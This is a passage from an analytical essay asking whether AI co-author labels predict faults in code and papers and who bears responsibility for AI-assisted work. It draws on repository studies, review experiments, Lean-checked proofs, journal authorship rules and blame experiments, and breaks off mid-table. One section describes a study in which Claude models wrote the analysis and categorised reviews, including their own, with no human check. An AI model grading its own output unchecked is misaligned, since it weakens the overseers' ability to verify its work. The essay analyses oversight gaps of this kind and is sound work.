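In most of these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled versions of the work were identical, so a lower rating could only come from the label. Outside an experiment, labelled work may be worse. A reader who marks it down is mistaken only if the label doesn't predict faults, or predicts them less strongly than the reader assumes.

The argument for marking down AI-labeled work assumes that AI-assisted work has more faults than other work, that the label identifies AI-assisted work, and that readers can't check the work directly. The third assumption depends on the reader. A reviewer who can run a program's tests learns more from the results than from any co-authorship trailer, but someone deciding whether to install the program can't read all its code and has to rely on outward signs.

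Much AI-assisted work has no label, so unlabelled work is a mixture of assisted and unassisted work. Readers can still reasonably trust labelled work less if it has more faults than unlabelled work, because those are the only two groups they can compare.

### Faults in labelled code

Xia and Miller (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* They followed code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, and counted a commit as an agent's work if its author fields or a co-author trailer named a coding agent. For each line added, they checked whether a later commit had changed or removed it, and why. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of other lines. After adjustment for repository and file type, corrections of all kinds were 49% more frequent on the agents' lines, with a confidence interval from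 5% to 112%.

The label predicts later bug fixes, but not strongly. After six months, about 960 of every 1,000 labelled lines had needed no bug fix, compared with 973 of every 1,000 unlabelled lines. Some of the lines changed in bug fixes may have been sound, because a fix often rewrites the code around a fault.

Xia and Miller warn that their human group must contain some unlabelled AI code, which probably shrinks the difference between the groups. But for a reader who has only the label, unlabelled code is the same mixture of human and AI work.

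Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they use agents mostly for new features, which may need more fixing than routine changes, the label would predict fixes even if the agents wrote code as well as people do. The adjustment for repository and file type removes only part of this problem. It also doesn't account for who used the agent, and less experienced developers may rely on agents more.

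How often later commits changed agents' lines, compared with human lines, also varied greatly between projects. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, later commits changed agents' lines about 6% more often relative to human lines. That suggests review matters, but the figure includes every later change, not just fixes. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined, including this one, together explained only 6% of the variation.

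Another study looked at labels inside the code itself. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and kept 19,816 in which AI had helped to write the code. They matched these with human-written files from the same repository, in the same language and, where possible, of similar length. They then ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, on both groups:

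| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 12.81 | 11.58 |
| Errors | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| High-risk security alerts | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Critical security alerts | 0.042 | 0.052 |

These comments don't help a reader predict ordinary errors, but they do give some reason for caution about security, depending on the language. In JavaScript, AI files had 4.02 high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines and human files had 1.14. In TypeScript, a closely related language, AI files had 0.078 and human files had 0.794. In Python, AI files had fewer alerts overall than human files.

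People who write "generated by ChatGPT" in a comment may not be typical AI users. Some may add it to warn about code they don't fully understand, and others because they are careful about recording sources. Claude Code adds its trailer automatically unless the user turns it off, so Mao's results may not apply to code with that trailer.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied about 302,600 commits with AI labels in git. The share that introduced at least one issue detectable by automated tools ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same tools on human commits, so the study can't show whether the label predicts more issues. About 89% of the issues were "code smells", minor problems such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Only 0.5% of the commits introduced a correctness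 issue. The labelled commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

### Review after firms adopt agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures the effects of AI without using labels, so its results don't depend on who adds them. It uses records of about 300 million work events, such as commits and meetings, at 718 firms. It compares changes at firms after they adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The number of finished tasks didn't rise detectably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

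This is good evidence that agents make more work for reviewers, if the early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. It is weaker evidence that agents' code has more faults. Reviewers may ask for more revisions because updates have become larger, or because they are more suspicious of AI code. And when a reviewer catches a fault, the author can correct it before release, so the code that reaches users could be just as reliable as before, even though reviewers spend more time on it.

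### Papers with detected AI text

Evidence about research papers is less direct because it comes from detecting AI text, not from labels. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated the share of AI text in each submission to ICLR 2024 and 2025 from word frequencies, much as He and Bu did for abstracts. It classed a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Reviewers who showed little sign of using AI gave these papers an average score of 4.15 out of 10, compared with 5.12 for the other papers.

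Sharma and colleagues point out that less experienced authors may be more likely both to use AI and to write weaker papers. If so, the AI didn't cause all of the difference in quality. A reader who knows nothing about the authors can still reasonably treat AI prose as a sign of a weaker paper, even if inexperience is the real reason. A reader who already knows the authors are experienced should give the AI prose less weight.

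Among accepted papers the gap disappeared, with average ratings of 6.48 for AI-assisted papers and 6.47 for the rest. But papers are accepted largely because of their ratings, so accepted papers should have similar ratings wherever their text came from, and the similarity doesn't show that the two groups have equally few faults.

Low ratings also do not show that a paper has many faults. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted papers lower for soundness (2.23 against 2.59), but they may have recognised AI prose and marked it down. If so, the ratings partly reflect a habit of marking down AI-assisted work, and using them to justify that habit would be circular.

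The result is also hard to apply to AI-use statements. In the latest year that Sharma and colleagues studied, only 3.31% of papers exceeded their threshold, whereas 64% of submissions to the next ICLR disclosed AI use. A statement that appears on most papers can't identify the few that would exceed the threshold. Most of those statements report editing, which may leave few traces in a paper's vocabulary.

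### Checked and unchecked work

Even if AI-assisted work starts out with more faults, the finished work may have fewer, because people may check it more often. Suppose that checked work is faulty 3% of the time whoever wrote it, unchecked AI work 12% of the time and unchecked human work 8%. These figures are invented, as are the shares of work that someone checks:

| | Faulty if checked | Faulty if unchecked | Share checked | Faulty overall |
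|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted work | 3% | 12% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Human work | 3% | 8% | 40% | 6.0% |

The overall error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.8% for AI-assisted work and 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 8% = 6.0% for human work. A reader who trusts work less because it has an AI label would therefore rank the two wrongly, even though an AI makes more mistakes than a person when nobody checks the work.

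With these fault rates, if people check 40% of human work, AI-assisted work is more reliable when they check more than two thirds of it. If they checked both kinds equally often, AI-assisted work would be less reliable unless they checked everything. So the reader needs to know how often people check each kind, which a co-author trailer doesn't show.

Knowing whether someone checked a particular piece of work would help more than an AI label. In the example, checking lowers the fault rate of AI work by nine percentage points and that of human work by five, while the fault rates of unchecked AI and human work differ by only four points. This is a reason to record verification separately from AI involvement, as some proposals for graded attribution do.

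It isn't clear whether people check AI-assisted work more often. Khojah's reviewers spent longer on code with an AI label, and the firms that Chen and Stratton studied spent longer on reviews after adopting agents. But agents let people produce code faster than anyone can read it. Xia and Miller argue that the time it took to write code used to keep the amount of reviewing manageable, and no longer does.

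### How much human review catches

A check only helps if it finds the faults. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find faults in *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review an AI's assertions instead of all its code, because assertions are much shorter.

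The 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for short Python functions. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion compared the result with a list that could still contain duplicates, so it would reject some correct results. Only 10% of participants noticed the error. Participants who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

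Plain-English explanations, which AI systems often supply with their code, didn't improve participants' accuracy overall. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation, and more confident than with no explanation.

If reviewers in the invented example performed like these participants, they would approve 51% of the faulty work and 74% of the sound work. Of the AI work that they approved, the faulty share would be

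(0.12 × 0.51) / (0.12 × 0.51 + 0.88 × 0.74) ≈ 8.6%,

instead of the 3% assumed earlier. For human work it would be 5.7%. If 80% of the finished AI work and 40% of the finished human work had passed such a review, the overall fault rates would be 9.3% and 7.1%. The reader who discounts the AI label would then be right after all.

Real reviews are probably better than this experiment suggests, because it was an online survey about isolated functions, whereas a reviewer can usually run tests and question the author. Kaufman and colleagues also excluded trivial assertions, some of which would have been easy to judge. But a confident reviewer may see no need for further tests. Deloitte's staff had reviewed the output that contained the false citations, so that report could also have truthfully stated that a person reviewed the work.

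### A proof checked by computer

In mathematics, some checks are so reliable that the origin of the work hardly matters. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It says roughly that waves can't stay extremely focused, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in the proof checker Lean the next day.

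Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. OpenAI published both the Lean version and the written proof, so others can repeat the check.

Someone who knew only that an AI had written the entire proof might reasonably have doubted it. Once Lean had accepted the proof, knowing that an AI wrote it was little help in judging whether the theorem was true. The AI label still matters for credit, and perhaps for guessing how readable the written version is.

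OpenAI announced a physics result at the same time, a proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory have a rigorous mathematical basis. Yang reports that experts, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing it. The label "produced by OpenAI's models" applied to both results, but readers had much better grounds for relying on the one checked in Lean.

The same contrast exists among papers by a single model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 188 papers that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October. It puts a "Lean" badge on groups of results that have a formal version. OpenAI warns, in notes that the catalogue quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The badge can help a reader choose among these papers, but an AI label can't, because it would be the same on all of them.

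A badge can still mislead a reader who doesn't know what Lean checked. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported that Lean had accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim there are infinitely many, and the check may not cover that larger claim.

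People also have to check that the formal statement means what the author says it does. This resembles the task that Kaufman's participants found hard, though many experts will read the statement of a famous conjecture. Most software and nearly all reports have no complete formal statement to check against, so their readers still depend on tests and human review.

### Fault rates from older models

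Fault rates for AI-assisted work can be out of date by the time researchers publish them. Xia and Miller's data end on 31 May 2026, so only code merged by early December 2025 could have a full 180 days of follow-up. Mao and colleagues collected files from repositories up to 2025, most of them mentioning ChatGPT. Kaufman's participants judged assertions from models that were already several years old and may have made different mistakes from current models.

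Better models should make fewer mistakes on the same task, but the fault rate of AI-labelled work may fall more slowly, or rise, because people give better models harder tasks. Knowing how much models have improved on a standard test is therefore not enough to update an old fault rate.

Mao's figures may be a fair guide to a file that someone labelled "generated by ChatGPT" in 2024, but a poor guide to a file written this month. The reader needs to know the date and preferably the model. The Linux kernel's shortened "Assisted-by: LLM" line leaves out the model. The trailer on the turtle commit names Claude Opus 4.8, but Liu's study gives only one figure for all versions of Claude up to March 2026.

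## Who is responsible for work with an AI co-author

A reader who can't judge how reliable a work is may still want to know who is responsible for it. Responsibility can mean four things. Credit is the recognition someone gets for good work. Causal contribution is the difference someone's actions made to the result. Accountability is the duty to answer for the work. Legal liability is what a court could order someone to do or pay.

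Causal contribution, credit, accountability and legal liability can belong to different parties. Claude contributed the most to the turtle fix's code, and Peter Wentworth may have contributed the diagnosis without credit in the commit. Storchaka is accountable to the Python project. Probably nobody is legally liable if the fix fails, because Python's licence offers the software without a warranty. Deloitte, by contrast, had a client that could demand its money back.

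### The argument against AI authors

ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, both reject AI authors because an author must be able to take responsibility for the work, and an AI system can't.

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, COPE (2023) stated that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It added that the tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. ICMJE likewise writes that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work".

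ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. Under the current rule, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors "should not list or cite AI and AI-assisted technologies as an author". ICMJE also warns in *Use of AI by Authors* that not disclosing AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

Both organisations hold the human authors accountable for everything. COPE makes them fully responsible for the manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", and liable for any breach of publication ethics. "Liable" here means answerable to journals and employers, not necessarily to a court.

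According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), answering for a work involves defending it, responding to challenges, revising or retracting it, and bearing the consequences. Current AI systems can do some of this, such as explaining a step in a proof or correcting a bug that someone points out. But they have no job or money to lose. ICMJE also expects the corresponding author to be available for questions after publication, whereas the company that runs a model can withdraw it at any time. Better models alone wouldn't remove these obstacles, though a law that let AI systems own property and sign contracts might remove some.

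### Authors who can't vouch for the whole paper

The other premise, that an author must answer for the work, is harder to apply to large teams. Habgood-Coote's *Against Authorship* mentions a physics paper with 5,154 authors. None of them could have checked all of it, so the paper would have no authors if each had to vouch personally for the whole.

ICMJE requires authors to be accountable for "all aspects of the work" by ensuring that questions about any part "are appropriately investigated and resolved". A doctor who can't judge the statistics can still do this by finding out who did them and insisting on an answer. ICMJE also expects authors to know which colleagues are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in their integrity. That is reasonable for a team of ten, but few people could have good reason for such confidence in thousands of colleagues.

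*When Authorship Fails* (Rennie et al., 1997) proposed dropping the idea of an author. A paper would instead list everyone who took part as a contributor, along with what each person did. Some contributors would also be *guarantors*, who answer for the integrity of the entire work. Almost 30 years later, Marušić observed that journals still hadn't made this change.

In March 2026 a group that included the editors of *Nature* and *JAMA* revived part of the idea. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026), the group accepts that not every author can realistically answer for everything. It wants all authors to be accountable for their own contributions, and at least some of them to serve, in effect, as guarantors by making sure that questions about any part of the work get resolved.

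The argument against AI authors is weaker but still holds if only the guarantors have to answer for the whole paper. An AI wouldn't need to be a guarantor to be an author, but it would have to answer for its own contribution, and it can't do that either.

Someone could also reject the milder premise and treat authorship purely as credit. The same group found that nearly all leading US research universities publish authorship guidelines, but only 42% explicitly connect credit with accountability.

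It isn't clear where an AI would fit in Rennie's scheme. A complete list of contributors would include an AI that took part in the work, but contributors also have to accept responsibility. Habgood-Coote avoids this problem by dividing authorship into four roles. Contributors put in labour. Writers assemble the paper and take responsibility for its coherence. Spokespeople answer for its claims as if they had made them in person, and guarantors stake their credibility on the main claim. An AI that drafted a whole paper could perhaps be a contributor but not its writer, because a writer has to take responsibility for the paper's coherence.

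### The case for naming an AI as an author

The best reason to put an AI on the byline is that people may otherwise get credit for work they didn't do. If a system designed a study, analysed the results and wrote the paper, a byline with only human names resembles ghost authorship, in which a paper doesn't name someone who helped write it. As many as a fifth of medical papers may have ghost authors, according to Habgood-Coote, often to hide links to drug companies. Supporters of AI authorship can concede that an AI isn't accountable and ask human guarantors to answer for the paper. The same people would be accountable as before, and the byline would more accurately show who did the work.

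*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) cites proposals for co-authorship between users and AI systems, modelled on academic practice. It also cites philosophers who think that AI-generated works have no author. A paper without an author could still have a guarantor who takes responsibility for it.

Some venues allow AI authors. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as first author. In software, Apache Kafka accepts AI co-author trailers.

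The main weakness of this case is that an AI-use statement can give the same information, in more detail, without suggesting that the AI is accountable. The byline does make the AI more visible. ICMJE notes that MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers, lists as authors whichever names appear on the byline, so someone browsing search results would never see an AI named only in the acknowledgements. But MEDLINE already lists some members of large research groups as collaborators instead of authors. A similar entry for AI systems would make them visible without calling them authors.

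### Sign-offs and co-author lines in code

Programmers have had a formal way of accepting one kind of accountability since 2004, when the Linux kernel introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin. The kernel's developers wanted a record of where code came from, after a company had claimed in court that Linux contained code it owned. Contributors accept the certificate by adding "Signed-off-by" and their name to a commit. In doing so, they certify one of three things:

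- They created the change, wholly or partly, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They based it on earlier work whose licence allows this.
- They received it from someone who certified one of these things, and haven't modified it.

Maintainers who pass the change along add their own sign-offs, so later readers can see whose hands it went through.

The certificate covers the right to submit code, not its quality, so someone can honestly sign off on a change full of bugs. It is also hard to apply to AI-written code. Someone who submits a change that a model wrote alone may wonder whether they "created" any of it. They can't claim to have received it from someone who certified it, because no one did. They also can't easily tell whether the model reproduced code from its training data.

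According to It's FOSS, the Linux kernel's ban on AI sign-offs grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated patches weren't welcome. The kernel's *coding assistants* document also makes the person who submits AI-assisted code responsible, among other duties, for reviewing all of it and "taking full responsibility for the contribution". A sign-off on such code therefore implies that the submitter has reviewed it, which the certificate itself doesn't state.

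Other projects try to protect accountability by removing the AI's name. On 24 July 2026, sedited (2026) proposed in *doc* that Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, add one line to its documentation to discourage contributors from naming AI agents as authors or co-authors of commits. The project's AI policy expects contributors to understand their changes. sedited argued that an AI co-author undermines this expectation, and that only someone capable of fully understanding a commit should be its co-author. Seven developers approved the proposal, none objected, and a maintainer merged it the next day.

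One of the seven, l0rinc, called crediting AI tools "a double-edged sword that also dissolves responsibility". Programmers don't name compilers or the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow as co-authors. l0rinc had learned a testing habit from a colleague but saw no need to credit him each time, because the habit was now l0rinc's own. On this view, someone who still wants to credit an AI hasn't absorbed its output well enough to take full responsibility for it.

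The comparison works for a habit but less well for text, because a model's code is in the commit word for word, whether or not the contributor has absorbed it. l0rinc's comment also ended with a note that two AI models had proofread it, that they weren't co-authors, and that any bad grammar was l0rinc's fault. That note is an AI label too, and a better one than the usual trailer, because readers can see from it what the models did and who is accountable.

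The reviewers' reasons also differ in how likely they are to hold as models improve. If a co-author only has to understand the commit, a good enough model might qualify. Another reviewer, w0xlt, argued that listing a tool as a co-author makes no sense because the people who push the code are solely responsible for it, an argument that doesn't depend on how capable the tool is.

The requests project goes further than Bitcoin Core and bans AI co-author lines. The developers of attrs, another Python library, have a similar ban in their *Generative AI / LLM Policy*, partly for legal reasons. They want a human behind every contribution who "unequivocally owns the copyright for all changes". Deleting the co-author line can't secure that ownership. US copyright law protects only what humans create, so if a model wrote a passage with little human input, there may be no copyright to own. In that case,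 the ban also removes the clue that would have led a maintainer to ask about copyright.

A project can credit an AI in its documentation but not in its commits. *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) compares commits to the signature on a contract and documentation to the credits of a film. The blogger removes Claude-style trailers from commits but lets the model be listed as an author on documentation it helped write. That policy became explicit after a user complained that the software had replaced the human authors on some pages with the model. The blogger fixed this bug by listing the people first. The signature comparison fits "Signed-off-by" better than the commit as a whole, since "Co-authored-by" began as a way to give credit.

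### What later reviewers lose

Deleting the co-author trailer leaves the contributor's duties unchanged, but reviewers lose information about the code's origin. The user who asked about the turtle fix in *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?* trusted the core developers to manage AI tools but still wanted the repository to record how they used them. A member of the Python team in *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* considered the trailer a courtesy to reviewers. Another participant in that thread argued against banning AI tools because a ban would drive their users to disguise where their code came from. Banning the trailer is much milder than banning AI, but it makes concealing the code's origin an official rule.

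Reviewers seem to care more about having a person answer for the code than about whether AI was used. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents didn't generally reject these. They said their willingness to review one depended on whether its purpose and scope were clear, whether someone had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and whether a person would respond to questions and maintain the code after merging. These are survey answers, so reviewers might behave differently when busy.

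None of those conditions requires removing the AI's name. A project could ask for a human sign-off and an "Assisted-by" line on the same commit. Removing the name would help accountability only if the name led people to shift blame to the AI.

### Whether a label shifts blame

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested how AI use affects what people think of the user. Between July and September 2023 they had 1,802 people in four countries read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. In some versions Robin wrote the post by hand, and in others a language model wrote it. The post was either full of useful information or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table compares a standard model such as ChatGPT with writing by hand:

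| Country | Change in credit for the useful post | Change in blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used AI but did not blame Robin significantly less, and British participants blamed Robin more. (The Singapore data can't be used for a comparison with writing by hand, because a programming error showed those participants information about language models.) Porsdam Mann and colleagues had predicted this *credit–blame asymmetry* in 2023, reasoning that credit depends on skill and effort, which AI reduces, whereas carelessness is enough for blame. One American participant wrote that if you publish something under your name, "it's your responsibility".

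Participants who read that the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing gave Robin about as much credit as for writing by hand, presumably because they counted the earlier effort.

These results suggest that disclosing AI use is a poor way to escape blame. However, Robin barely read the post, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge an author who checks AI work carefully and misses a mistake. Participants also rated only Robin, so they couldn't blame the AI.

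*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) let people blame both the user and the AI. In its first experiment, 50 participants read about a single incident involving a user and an AI system, and gave average blame ratings of 78.4 to the AI and 45.0 to the user. This doesn't contradict the results about Robin, because people can blame an AI heavily without blaming the user less. The experiment had no version of the story in which the user acted alone, so it can't show whether the AI's involvement reduced blame for the user.

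*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) compared delegating a decision to a person with delegating it to a die. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, dividing 20 points worth 3 Swiss francs each. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the other two players 1 point each. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two players disadvantaged by the unfair split could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others. In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time.

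| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A, delegation to B | Points taken from A, delegation to a die |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 4.64 |
| A delegated the choice | 1.31 | 2.98 |

Delegating to a person cut A's punishment by 69%, and delegating to a die cut it by 36%. B, who had made the choice, lost 3.96 points. The prospect of punishment also raised the share of people in A's role who delegated from 17% to 56%.

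Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility that partly explains this pattern. A player is responsible for an unfair split to the extent that their move made it more likely, and chance bears no responsibility. Suppose the punishers correctly anticipated how everyone in the first version would behave. They would then put the probability of an unfair split at 38.9% before A moved and at 40% after A delegated. B's choice raised it to 100%. A's share of the total increase is

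(40 − 38.9) / (100 − 38.9) ≈ 2%.

About a quarter of the points that punishers took from A and B came from A, so they held A more responsible than the measure implies. When A delegates to the die, A is fully responsible under the measure only if delegating makes the unfair split more likely. Given how players behaved, the probability of that split fell from about 49% before A moved to 40% after A delegated, yet punishers still took 2.98 points from A.

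An AI co-author seems to make choices, as B does, but like the die, it has no money to take away. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that people shifted blame even to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits, but not to one who merely started a random draw. The appearance of choosing may therefore matter more than any power to prevent the harm.

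The wording of a label could affect who seems responsible. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that describing an AI as an agent or as a tool changes how people allocate responsibility for its art. "Assisted-by" makes an AI sound more like a tool than "Co-authored-by" does, so it might keep more of the blame on the human while still letting reviewers know that an AI was involved.

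None of these experiments tested the effect of the label alone by showing people a commit or paper that turned out to be faulty and varying only whether it had an AI co-author. The evidence about Robin comes closest, and it gives little support to the fear that observers will excuse the human. l0rinc may instead have worried that contributors who name an AI feel less responsible and check less. Bartling and Fischbacher's players delegated more when they could be punished, which makes this plausible, but they had money at stake and knew that others would judge them.

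### Full responsibility for unchecked work

Authors can also accept full responsibility for work that none of them did or checked. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well three Claude models catch faulty code changes. The 90 changes they reviewed were to Django, a tool for building websites, and had all passed a standard set of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the faulty changes at low effort and 45% at high effort.

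According to the acknowledgements, an AI agent running Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the paper. Claude models also sorted the reviews into categories ("codes"), for example by whether a rejection named the actual fault, and "no person checked these codes". The three authors write that they reviewed the analysis, figures and text and "take full responsibility for the content of this paper".

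| Part of the work | Who did it | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts, statistics, figures and draft | Claude Opus 5.5 | The authors reviewed the analysis, figures and text |
| Deciding which changes were faulty | Existing tests, then AI agents applying written rules | Each author checked 30 of the 90 changes, and the first author ruled on proposed corrections |
| Sorting the reviews into categories | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | None |

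The three authors could probably satisfy ICMJE's conditions for authorship without having written any of the draft, because critically reviewing a text counts as much as drafting it. Claude arguably did more of the work than any of them, but it can't agree to be accountable.

"Full responsibility" is credible as a promise to investigate and correct mistakes. It can't mean the authors vouch for the unchecked categories, since nobody knows how many are wrong. ICMJE asks authors to review AI-generated content carefully, so a medical journal might not accept the promise as a substitute for that review. Other researchers can't fully check these results either, because Shen and colleagues keep the final category for each item private.

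The disclosure helps readers decide which findings to rely on. The comparison between low and high effort depends on labels that people checked, but the finding that 146 of 205 rejections of faulty changes named the actual fault depends on categories that people did not check. Opus and Sonnet each categorised all the reviews, including their own.

Opus also judged whether each original bug report required what the failing test checked. For 32 of the 55 faulty changes, it decided that the report didn't. Without those 32, the evidence no longer supports the paper's main conclusions about accuracy. No person validated these judgments, but this appears only in the discussion of limitations, so someone who read only the acknowledgements would miss it.

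According to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the computer science conference STOC requires every 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work, to show that the authors understand it. The program committee allows authors to use AI, but says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython* similarly requires programmers to be able to explain their changes in their own words if a maintainer asks.

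Anyone can copy a sentence accepting full responsibility, but explaining a proof on video takes some preparation. The video also identifies at least one person who can discuss the paper, much like Habgood-Coote's spokesperson. An author could still read out an AI-written explanation, and a maintainer's follow-up questions would expose this more easily than a recording would.

A person can also understand a paper without having checked it. A co-author on the Shen paper could probably give a good talk about the experiment and still not know how many of the categories are wrong. To find out, someone would have to go through a sample of them by hand.

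## What CRediT contributor roles record and leave out

Many journals print a list of who did what on a paper, so a reader with a question about the statistics can see whom to ask. A common vocabulary for these lists is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which dates from 2014 and divides research into 14 kinds of work. In 2022 the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body, made it a formal standard. The definitions below are shortened from NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022):

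| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data |
| Formal analysis | Statistical, mathematical or computational analysis |
| Funding acquisition | Getting the money |
| Investigation | Performing experiments or collecting data |
| Methodology | Designing methods and creating models |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the research |
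| Resources | Providing materials, patients, instruments or computing |
| Software | Writing and testing code |
| Supervision | Oversight and leadership, including mentoring |
| Validation | Verifying that results and other outputs are reproducible |
| Visualization | Preparing figures and other displays of data |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft, including substantive translation |
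| Writing – review & editing | Critical review, commentary or revision |

The submitting or corresponding author usually fills in the CRediT statement. NISO's *For researchers* explains that one person can hold several roles, several people can share one, and authors can leave out any that don't apply. When people share a role, a journal may also ask who was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", but these degrees are optional and aren't part of the standard. Holding a role doesn't make someone an author, and NISO wants the people in the acknowledgements to have roles too.

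### How well the roles work among people

The meaning of author order depends on the field. U-CHASS (2026), a research group in Granada, reports that González-Salmón and colleagues compared author order with contribution roles in hundreds of thousands of articles. They found differences between disciplines large enough that position alone may misrepresent who deserves credit.

According to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026), contribution statements should also expose ghost authors and gift authorship, in which someone who contributed nothing is listed as an author. They probably work better against gift authorship, because a gift author has to claim a specific task, which is a riskier lie than accepting a place on the byline. Anyone who leaves a ghost author off the byline can also leave them out of the roles. CASRAI, which hosted CRediT before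 NISO, also expected it to reduce disputes between authors.

CRediT is widely used but far from universal. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (2026) that 22.5% of the 2024 articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in a large database included the roles. The publisher PLOS requires the roles and stores them as structured data. Many other publishers only print them in a paragraph at the end of the paper, which databases can't easily use.

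Authors who use CRediT rarely use all 14 of its roles, according to Yang, Yu and Liu's *How do data authors perform in data-intensive research activities?*, a study of 1,513 papers that describe datasets. Because empty roles are normal, a reader can't tell whether nobody did that kind of work or nobody claimed it. Some authors also misuse the roles they fill in. Yang and colleagues describe research on clinical trials in which authors failed to distinguish drafting a manuscript from editing it.

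These studies don't check the statements they analyze, so they don't show whether co-authors would agree on who did what. The form doesn't guarantee agreement either, since NISO only advises journals to check "where possible" that contributors could confirm their roles. The studies also don't test whether the person named for a task can answer questions about it. When people do the work themselves, it is still reasonable to assume they can, because it is hard to carry out an analysis without making choices and remembering some of the reasons for them. That assumption is less reliable when an AI agent does the work, because someone can now obtain a complete analysis without having made the choices.

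### A CRediT statement for an agent's paper

Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, a paper from November, tested a way of classifying texts with a language model without retraining it. Claude, working through Claude Code, did much of the research. The authors "left the technical decisions to the agent" and checked the results. If a journal asked them for a CRediT statement, the main entries would look like this:

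| Role | Who did the work | Is there a person to name? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | The authors set the goals and constraints, and Claude proposed the ideas to test | Yes |
| Methodology | Claude designed the classifiers and the rules for choosing among them | Doubtful |
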